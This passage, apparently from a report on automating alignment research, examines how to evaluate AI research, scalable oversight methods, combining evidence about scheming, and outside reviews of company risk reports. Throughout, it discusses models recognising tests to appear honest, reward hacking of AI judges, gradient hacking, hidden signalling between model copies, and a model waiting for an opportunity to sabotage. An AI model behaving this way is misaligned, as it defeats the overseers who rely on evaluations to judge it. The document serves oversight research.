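Most of these tests use problems from capabilities research. The results probably carry over to alignment problems that already have a trusted score. TasteVal includes tasks on human preferences and adversarial prompts, which overlap with alignment. Chen and colleagues found that agents could choose their own experiments successfully when benchmarks measured the failure the agents were trying to fix.

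We have much less reason to expect this on problems without a score. Suppose a model lies less often after a new kind of training. It may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests of honesty. The most valuable experiment would distinguish these explanations, but running it would not raise any benchmark score. TasteVal would count that experiment as wasted computing unless it led to a higher score later.

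Three models took both TasteVal and the test of recovering hidden experiments from safety papers, and they ranked differently on the two. Opus 4.8 had the highest compute multiplier on TasteVal (0.84), followed by GPT-5.5 (0.47) and GPT-5.4 (0.21). But with 64 proposals per paper, Opus 4.8 recovered the fewest hidden claims, an average of about 14 out of 36, while GPT-5.5 recovered 21 and GPT-5.4 between 18 and 19. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and the second test is a doubtful measure of taste. Still, the results give developers a reason not to assume that the most efficient model on TasteVal will plan the best safety experiments.

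TasteVal also doesn't test the decisions that people have mostly kept for themselves. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Opus 5.5's score is a good reason to let it design experiments on a problem that people have chosen and can measure, but not to let it choose the problem.

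A developer could build a closer test with models that have planted flaws, like those in AuditBench. The agent would observe some suspicious behaviour and choose experiments to work out which of several possible explanations was right. Because the developer knows the answer, it could measure how much compute the agent needed to find it, as TasteVal does, and penalise confident wrong answers more heavily than admissions of uncertainty. The agent should not see a score while it works. This test would reward experiments that rule out a wrong explanation, although success with planted flaws might not carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

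## Checking research that no experiment can settle

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know what it is, so they can score an agent's attempt to find it. Some alignment work has no known answer, and no experiment would reveal one. Examples include a definition of honesty for AI systems, an argument that some kind of training leads to scheming, and a judgement about what a test of today's model implies for the next one. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research.

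### Finding a flaw and certifying that there is none

If an AI reviewer names an important gap in an argument, a person can usually check whether the gap is real, but if the reviewer reports that nothing important is missing, the person has nothing specific to check.

This asymmetry came up in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research. One participant had already encountered it with language models, which sometimes praised a theory without mentioning that it rested on a basic confusion.

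The value of a clean report depends on how often the reviewer finds flaws that exist. Suppose that 30% of an agent's arguments have a serious flaw and that people can recognise and dismiss false alarms. If the reviewer finds 60% of the serious flaws, about 15% of the arguments it passes still have one. If it finds 90%, the figure falls to about 4%. But the developer can't measure this detection rate on real arguments, because that would require a list of all their flaws, including those nobody has found.

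Others in the discussion suggested a lower standard. A reviewer might be good enough if it raised every problem it knew about, or if it missed no more than human researchers do. Carlsmith added that the difficulty is similar in other fields if the AI isn't deliberately holding back. A developer that asks an agent for a better model design can't be sure of getting its best idea either. Missing a flaw in a safety case, though, is far worse than missing a design idea.

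### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Before relying on AI reviewers for this work, a developer needs to know how well they judge arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into a single score for reasoning about questions that evidence cannot settle. Most of the team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the rest at Anthropic.

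The largest benchmark, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has 560 short texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 arguments against them, on topics such as philosophy, decision theory and risks from AI. The ratings are for the arguments, not the conclusions. The team's earlier account of the dataset, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), explains that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but opponents often agree about which arguments are important.

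One text in LMCA is an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what somebody believes, and all three raters gave the critique an overall score of 0 or 0.05 out of 1. Another critique identifies the hidden moral claim in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters gave it 0.95 or 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first critique 0.9.

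Raters score each argument on seven dimensions:

- centrality, meaning how much the position depends on the point under attack
- strength, meaning how well the argument attacks that point
- correctness
- clarity
- the amount of irrelevant material
- whether the argument sticks to a single issue
- overall quality

Emery Cooper, a researcher at Redwood, rated all but 16 of the arguments. Other researchers rated some of them too, bringing the total to 2,140 ratings. Four to six people independently rated a set of about 50 arguments, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, the team expects even an ideal judge to score only about 85.

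ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model should not assign a higher probability to an AI system being conscious and able to suffer than to it being conscious. The index uses 567 such constraints, which the team checked by hand.

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) has 407 multiple-choice questions, mostly about agents that face accurate predictions of their behaviour or interact with copies of themselves. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40%.

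The index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and the other two benchmarks 20% each, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. The highest realistic score is about 91, based on 85 for LMCA and 100 for each of the others. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expected LMCA to start saturating in about a year. Claude Fable 5 had already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so DTBench can now do little to distinguish the best models.

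A high score would not show that a model reaches the right conclusions. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency as a reason to distrust a model, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. The LMCA ratings are also partly subjective, and most come from one person. In an earlier version with 951 critiques, those written by AI models were disproportionately weak, while the team's long ones were almost always strong. The team warned that a model might score well just by recognising these differences in style.

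The team reports that the LMCA raters agreed with one another more than they agreed with the models, but experts can agree and still be wrong. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page on real visitors. They agreed strongly with one another but were right only 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. Judging web pages is very different from judging philosophical arguments, but the visitors' behaviour showed that the experts were wrong, and the LMCA raters have no similar check on mistakes they share.

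For a developer, the most important limitation of LMCA is that it only tests whether a model can judge an objection somebody has already made, which is easier than finding one. The team hopes to also measure whether models can come up with good objections themselves. One model would write a new critique, and another would rate it, using human-rated critiques as examples. This would be closer to what a reviewer has to do, although a model that finds one good objection may still miss a more serious one.

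### One claim, three methods

Scalable oversight means helping people judge work that is too hard or too plentiful for them to judge unaided. Bowkis and colleagues name three proposals from 2018: debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification. An invented example shows what a person would have to do under each.

Suppose an agent puts a newly trained model through 500 conversations in which lying is supposed to earn the model a higher score. The model lies in only five, and the agent writes, "This experiment shows that the model is honest." But in 140 of the conversations, the model mentions in its reasoning that it might be taking a test. The person who must approve the claim doesn't have time to read them all.

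In **debate**, two copies of an AI system argue for and against the claim, and the person decides who is right. The opponent points to the 140 conversations. The defender replies that the model was just as honest in the other 360. The opponent answers that the model had nothing to gain by lying in those, and quotes one. The person can read that conversation and decide whether it gave the model a reason to lie, which is much easier than judging the whole experiment.

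Debate relies on each side's incentive to expose the other's mistakes, and assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. It partly addresses the asymmetry, because a clean result means an opponent looked for a flaw and couldn't find a convincing one. But if both debaters have the same blind spot, neither will raise the problem.

In **recursive reward modelling**, the person starts by rating AI work on smaller jobs, such as summarising conversations or judging whether a conversation gave the model a reason to lie. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and the developer uses it to train assistants for each job. The person then judges the whole claim with the assistants' help. One assistant finds the conversations that mention a test, and another finds those that gave the model a reason to lie. The developer uses these assisted judgements to train a new reward model, which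 grades the research agent. If the assistants have learned to write summaries that only look complete, the person may approve a bad claim.

In **iterated amplification**, the person splits the claim into questions, such as whether the model had a reason to lie and whether it could recognise a test. Copies of an AI system answer the questions, splitting them further if necessary, and the person combines the answers into a verdict. The developer then trains the AI to reach the same verdicts by itself, and the person uses the improved AI to help with harder claims. The person mainly judges which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. If nobody asks whether the model could recognise a test, the verdict won't account for that possibility, and the AI will learn to ignore it too.

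### Whether debate improves people's judgement

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

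Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was the false one about half the time. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

The debate group's result is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right at the end, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The group also began ten points below the comparison group, so part of its rise may be recovery from an unlucky start. But accuracy also rose in two more groups after they read debates, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. These groups then discussed the debates, which added almost nothing. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which would be hard to explain by chance.

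People's confidence after a debate was a useful signal of whether their judgements were correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy was 75%. Only 28% of the judgements met that threshold, so a developer would need another way to decide the rest.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. A developer that replaces people with AI judges to save time can't assume that debate will still help.

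*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly found that people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical techniques such as jargon and extra length shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

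*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports more discouraging results in a setting closer to ordinary review, where people already know the AI's answer. The researchers told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Some participants read its arguments for both possible answers before questioning it, which helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. In another study, participants checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. A developer should therefore try to get a person's verdict on a claim before telling them the AI's conclusion.

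Judging is harder during training, because agents learn what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. When the judge saw only the model's solution, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the judge also read a critic's objections, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

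Debate alone did not prevent reward hacking. In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more, so the team limited how much it could write. The study is also only indirect evidence about judging fuzzy research, because it had no human judges and used mathematics, where correctness is clear-cut.

These methods may also work less well as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger.

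### Whether splitting up the work helps

Recursive reward modelling and amplification both assume that people judge better when AI systems do part of the work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks and answered them, people answered the subtasks it was unsure about, and the model combined the answers.

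On questions where the AI had been least confident, this raised accuracy by 10 percentage points for fact-checking, 25 for reading long texts and 18 for very hard exam questions. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers think the subtasks covered what each conversation was about but not whether the speaker was being deceptive. In the honesty example, someone could similarly check every number in the experiment without asking whether the model recognised the test. With only 191 questions across all the subjects, the size of each gain is uncertain.

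*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) reports a larger study with 416 people and 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. People worked alone, chose from up to three AI-generated answers, or worked through subtasks written by an AI, which had already filled in the ones it was confident about. The table shows how often the most common verdict of three people was right.

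| | No help | Suggested answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Subtasks slightly raised overall accuracy, but people who used them corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes and approved more unsafe plans. One reason may be that they were mostly reviewing the AI's work. In a set of questions about different cultures, the AI had filled in 96% of the subtasks. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the drop in corrections.

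In the same study, on 12.7% of all the questions, unaided people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. The team tried many automatic ways of choosing between them, but on average even the best did no better than relying on whichever source was more accurate overall.

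People may check claims better if an AI shows them evidence without its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system checked facts with 87.7% accuracy, and people took over when it was unsure. They relied on the AI too much when they could see its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did not, and their combined accuracy with the AI reached 91.3%. The benefit disappeared as participants gained practice, so a developer would need to keep checking that the help still worked.

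For the honesty claim, this suggests that an assistant should show the person the relevant conversations without saying whether they prove the model honest. The assistant's choice of conversations could still mislead the person, so someone should also read a random sample.

Methods with several levels also assume that judging a critique is easier than judging the original work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 people on questions that were too hard for most of them. On mathematics, participants got 44% right alone and 69% right after comparing two answers from a large AI model. They got 70% right when they also saw two AI critiques of those answers, but 66% after one more level of critiques.

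These percentages are consistent with a test of 64 questions, so the rise from 69% to 70% would be one more correct answer. On an English test with a smaller model, accuracy rose from 59% to 67% and then fell to 64%. A first round of critiques may therefore help people judge AI work, but there is little reason to expect further rounds to help.

### When the parts are still fuzzy

No one in these experiments judged a research conclusion, which may be harder to split into clear questions. Bowkis and colleagues object that the original proposals assume one person can give a clear, correct answer to each subtask. But one subtask of a safety assessment might be to judge what an experiment on a model organism shows about the next model, which is itself a fuzzy task. A mistake in that judgment could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment.

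The honesty claim has the same problem. Counting the conversations that mention a test is clear-cut, but someone also has to decide whether a model's refusal to lie for a slightly higher score is any evidence of how it would behave with much more at stake.

Bowkis and colleagues answer their own objection by arguing that splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. They also point out that these methods cannot yet combine pieces of evidence that share weaknesses.

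Splitting a claim into parts can make the overall verdict less accurate, even if each part is easier to judge. Suppose a claim is true only if all five of its parts are true, and a person judges each part correctly 90% of the time. They must judge all five parts correctly to accept a true claim, which happens 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. If exactly one part is false, they accept the claim only if they misjudge that part and judge the other four correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 7% of the time. If half of the claims are true and the rest each have one false part, the person is right about 76% of them. Someone who could judge 80% of whole claims correctly would do better without splitting them.

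Splitting a claim into parts may still be safer, because most of these mistakes are false alarms. A false alarm identifies a particular part that a second person can check, whereas nobody has a reason to recheck a false claim once it has been accepted.

However, this advantage depends on people noticing the false part. If that part is fuzzy and they catch the error only 40% of the time, they will accept 0.6 × 0.9⁴ = 39% of these false claims. A developer should therefore spend most of its experts' time on the fuzziest parts.

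Someone also has to decide whether the list of parts is complete, which brings back the original asymmetry. A partial solution is to ask two reviewers for separate lists of possible problems and see how much the lists overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many of the animals they catch they had caught before.

If one reviewer finds eight real problems, another finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together the reviewers have found ten, so they have probably missed about two. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. Two copies of the same model would make the estimate too low, so, as with replication, the developer should use different models, or a model and a person.

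### Testing the methods with non-experts

A developer can test an oversight method on questions that are hard for most people but easy for experts. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving such questions to non-experts, letting them use the method, and comparing their verdicts with the experts'. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) calls this design a "sandwich", in which a non-expert supervises, a model does the work, and an expert can reliably evaluate the result.

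Specialists in honesty testing would first decide whether the experiment supports the honesty claim. Programmers with no experience in alignment research would then judge the same claim, some unaided and some after reading a debate. Suppose that over many such claims, unaided programmers are right 55% of the time, programmers who read a debate are right 70% of the time, and specialists working alone are right 85% of the time. Debate would then close half the gap in accuracy between unaided programmers and specialists.

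The developer should also compare the method with simply accepting the AI's answer. In a 2022 experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that their advantage was probably partly due to people knowing some answers that the model didn't. They could have done well by answering those questions themselves and trusting the model on the rest, without learning to spot its mistakes. This gap in knowledge will shrink as models learn more.

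Results for sound and flawed claims need to be reported separately. If Shi and colleagues had reported only overall accuracy, their subtasks would have looked like a small success. The test also has to be fairly large, because with 100 flawed claims, the share that people catch has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, as large as many of the effects in this section.

Suitable questions may be difficult to find. As with TASTE, keeping only questions that experts agree on would leave out many of the fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using completed research that is too recent to be in a model's training data. The results of that research are known, even if experts would have disagreed about them beforehand.

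They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team uses AI help to look for them. This would show which kinds of error people miss and how much they should trust a report that nothing is wrong. The exercise would cover only errors that the first team and its agent thought of hiding.

If a method fails on questions that experts can answer, a developer has little reason to trust it on questions that nobody can answer. Success would be weaker evidence, because a non-expert mostly lacks knowledge that an AI assistant can supply and an expert can confirm, while on the hardest alignment questions the experts themselves may lack the right concepts.

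## Judging a body of research by the safety estimate it supports

Debate and decomposition help people check one claim at a time, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine many claims into one judgement. That judgement is the overall safety assessment, the calibrated estimate of scheming risk that Bowkis and colleagues want automated alignment research to produce.

The assessment could be a formal safety case, a company's risk report, or the opinion of one person or AI system who has considered the evidence. Early in the automation of alignment research, it might come from a survey of a company's research staff.

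In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps produce the evidence about its successor. If the successor will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover scheming and also estimate whether people will be able to judge the successor's research well enough to assess the model after it.

### How sound papers add up to a wrong estimate

Suppose an agent has written ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming. Every paper may be correct and report its own uncertainty honestly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the papers can still mislead a developer if they share an assumption. Their example is the persona selection model, a theory that a language model acts like a character it learned from its training text. If all ten papers rely on this theory and it is wrong, the evidence in all of them may be unreliable.

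Suppose ten papers each report one test, which a safe model passes with probability 0.9 and a scheming model passes with probability 0.3. A new model passes all ten. Each pass is three times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, so if the results are independent, together they favour safety by 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. If the developer initially thought there was a 20% chance of scheming, the odds were already 4 to 1 in favour of safety. They are now 236,196 to 1, and the risk of scheming is about 1 in 236,000.

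Now suppose that all ten tests assume the model can't tell a test from real use, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes each test with probability 0.9, just as a safe one does. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

Almost all of this comes from the second term, the case where the assumption fails. A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the papers' combined likelihood ratio is only about 10 to 1 in favour of safety. The final odds of safety are about 40 to 1, a risk of about 2.4%.

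| Papers | Odds for safety if independent | Risk of scheming | Odds for safety with the shared assumption | Risk of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 7.7% | 2.5 to 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 2.7% | 5 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 0.3% | 9 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.0004% | 10 to 1 | 2.4% |

With the shared assumption, the odds from the papers cannot exceed 10 to 1, however many the agent writes. The first four papers provide most of the evidence, and an eleventh would add almost nothing. But a study that cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would raise the odds to about 100 to 1 and lower the risk to about 0.25%.

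Varying the assumptions behind the papers helps almost as much. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the odds in favour of safety based on all ten papers would be about 93 to 1. As with proposals, the value of a paper therefore depends on what other research the developer has.

A 2.4% risk also accumulates over generations of models. If a developer accepted it for ten models in a row and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one was scheming would be about 22%.

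### Where the shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written papers to share more errors than human-written ones do. Agents often have the same weights and training data, and agents that learned from the same reward model inherit its biases. The human reviewers also share biases, and the papers may use the same methods and concepts. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can, so there are more possible links between papers to find.

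Some links between papers are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others may not show up even if someone compares every pair of papers, because a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are related. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record whether each landed heads and whether they matched, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

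The links can also change suddenly. Researchers may reasonably assume that today's models can't do gradient hacking, or manipulate their own training to influence what they learn. If the next model can, every paper that relied on this assumption could fail at once.

A developer could avoid much of this complexity by having an agent choose a few key papers for the assessment. Bowkis and colleagues note that the developer would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

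### Scoring the estimate

A developer can score probability estimates once it knows what happened. A common method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability of an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

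The score rewards honest estimates. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score for an estimate *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A team that exaggerates a risk, or understates it to please its managers, will score worse on average.

The Brier score also improves when estimates separate dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose one of 20 models is scheming. A team that gives every model a 5% chance of scheming is well calibrated and scores 0.0475. Another team gives two models, including the schemer, a 50% chance and the other 18 a 0% chance. It is also well calibrated, but its score is better (0.025, where lower is better) because its estimates are more informative.

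However, the Brier score barely penalizes overconfidence about rare events. A team that gave each of the 20 models a 1% chance would score 0.0491, almost the same as the team that said 5%, even though it understated the risk fivefold. The logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, penalizes overconfidence more heavily. If the model in the ten-paper example turned out to be scheming, the estimates of 2.4% and 1 in 236,000 would get Brier scores of 0.95 and almost exactly 1, but logarithmic scores of 3.7 and 12.4. The logarithmic score therefore seems better for safety assessments, where false confidence is the main danger.

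Neither score can make up for a lack of outcomes. A developer makes one assessment per model and may release only a few major models a year. If ten models in a row turned out not to be scheming, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Ruling out rates above 2.4% would take about 120 models with no schemers, and by then the early results would be weak evidence about the latest models.

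The developer may not learn the true outcomes either. If a model schemes successfully, the developer would record it as safe, so a badly overconfident team could appear well calibrated.

### Forecasting linked events with known answers

One substitute is to test the skill on questions whose answers can be checked. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents forecast sets of correlated events, which would show whether the agents can combine pieces of evidence that share weaknesses. The questions could come from recently completed research, as in tests of oversight methods.

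The questions need to cover several events together. Suppose an agent correctly gives each of two experiments a 70% chance of replicating. If it treats them as independent, it will put the chance that both fail at 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But the experiments use the same method, and both experiments in such a pair fail 25% of the time. Scoring the two forecasts separately would not reveal the mistake. On the question of whether both fail, the agent's expected Brier score is 0.213, compared with 0.188 for a forecaster who says 25%. About 120 unrelated pairs would be enough to detect this difference fairly reliably, and a developer could collect that many much sooner than it could release 120 models.

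Some studies of research taste had models predict experimental results, but they scored each prediction separately, so they did not test whether a model can forecast which results will fail together. A good score on such forecasts would be useful evidence about an agent, but the agent might still misjudge research on scheming. Past replications show how often two studies with the same method fail together, and researchers have no comparable record for tests of scheming.

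### Mapping the dependencies

Safety engineers face a similar problem when they combine evidence about aircraft or power stations. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Bloomfield and Rushby to use Bayesian networks in safety cases. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain claim and an arrow from each claim to any claim it affects. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

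In the ten-paper example, one node would represent whether the model is scheming and another whether the shared assumption is true. Both would have arrows to all ten test results. The table for each result would give a 0.3 chance of a pass if the model is scheming and the assumption is true, and 0.9 in the other three cases.

A program can then calculate how the results affect every claim. After ten passes, the probability that the assumption is false rises only from 10% to about 12%. The developer has therefore learned almost nothing about the tests' main weakness, which suggests that the next study should test the assumption directly.

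The network also shows which numbers matter most. If the assumption has a 2% chance of being false, the risk of scheming after ten passes is about 0.5%. If the chance is 20%, the risk is about 4.8%. The risk estimate depends heavily on this number, which someone probably had to guess. A developer could ask several people to estimate it separately and report the range of risks their estimates produce.

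A network can't include an assumption nobody has noticed, and its precise output may make people forget this. Networks are most useful for making a team write down its assumptions so that outsiders can challenge them.

### Compressing many papers into a few

Bowkis and colleagues also propose compactification, in which an agent would periodically produce a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The new studies would score higher if its predictions were more accurate.

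Compactification would let people check a handful of studies instead of thousands of papers. With fewer pieces of evidence, an assessment would also have fewer links between them. Unlike choosing a few key papers, compactification has a score that a developer could use in training. Bowkis and colleagues list compactification as an idea for future research and report no test of it.

The score measures how well the new studies represent the old ones, not whether the old ones were right. If all ten papers in the example shared a false assumption, new studies built on the same assumption would predict the papers' conclusions very well.

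Training on the score could also hide bad news. Suppose 97 of 100 papers reach a reassuring conclusion and three report a serious problem. New studies that ignored the problem would lead the second agent to predict a reassuring conclusion for all 100, and it would be right 97% of the time. The developer could instead score the two groups of papers separately and average the results, and the same predictions would then score only 50%.

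If both agents are copies of one model, the first might also convey conclusions through wording that the second recognises but people don't. To check for this, the developer could have a different model or a person make some of the predictions.

### METR's review of a real verdict

AI companies already publish verdicts on the safety of their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this rating had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report, and that Anthropic also raised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters). A single unnoticed fault can therefore undermine a published verdict.

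A rating of catastrophic harm is different from the estimate Bowkis and colleagues want, because a scheming model could still have a low rating if it was too weak to do much damage or if safeguards were likely to stop it.

Anthropic supports its misalignment rating with eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and it gives four arguments for this. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and its analysis of how it trained the current models each suggest only that the misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

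The combined verdict is stronger than any of its parts, which is reasonable if the parts are fairly independent, but they probably overlap. If models behave well because they recognise tests, the tests of the current models are less reliable, and so is much of what Anthropic believes about earlier ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may share blind spots with the models being assessed.

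In October, METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

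This support is weaker than the shared conclusion suggests. An argument from limited capabilities becomes less convincing as models become more capable, so it gives a developer little help with the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a company's process produces a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance of high risk should lower that estimate only to about 17% after a "low" verdict. Outside reviewers should therefore ask what the report would have looked like if the model had been dangerous.

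METR had raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. That conclusion relied partly on the model's weeks of use without a major incident, which is weak evidence about a model that might wait for a better opportunity. In its online summary, METR (2026) said it disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since the model may have recognised some of them.

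METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk of AI systems automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

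These reviews show that outsiders can find weaknesses in an argument even when they accept its conclusion. But agreement between Anthropic and METR doesn't establish that either is well calibrated, because calibration is measured by comparing estimates with what actually happens.

Reviewers' findings depend on what they can see. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal risk report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument made sense but could not check the experiments behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during that process.

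The internal report still included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have been too reassured.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove, so investigators should focus on producing new evidence. If they publish it, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. Otherwise a company could choose a lenient evaluator and nobody would be able to tell. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and says METR did not publish the prompts or code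 from an earlier investigation.

To make a word like "low" easier to score, the company would have to state the probability it has in mind, along with the assumptions that, if false, could make several of its arguments fail together. Publishing evidence would not make the word easier to score. Once the company had stated its assumptions, reviewers could give their own probability for each one, ideally before they see the company's.

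## Deciding what to train on, what to select with and what to hold back

Before the research starts, a developer should decide how to use each measure, because some uses are hard to undo. Once agents have trained on a test, for example, passing it is much weaker evidence that their work is good.

A company that wants its next model to be honest might give its agents three tasks. The first is to look for a training method that makes the model lie less, as measured by benchmarks. The second is to write and rank 200 research proposals, of which the company can carry out only ten. The third is to draft a safety assessment that estimates how likely the model is to be scheming.

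### Sorting the tasks

The company can sort these tasks by asking how it would find out that an answer was wrong. For the training method, a program can score the model on new questions within an hour. The company can test some of the proposals by carrying them out, but this takes weeks and experts have to judge some of the results. If the safety assessment is wrong, the company may find out only after releasing the model, or never.

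The parts of a single task can also need sorting. For example, the company should reward agents for a low count of lies only after people have checked that the conversations gave the model a real reason to lie.

### Giving each measure one use

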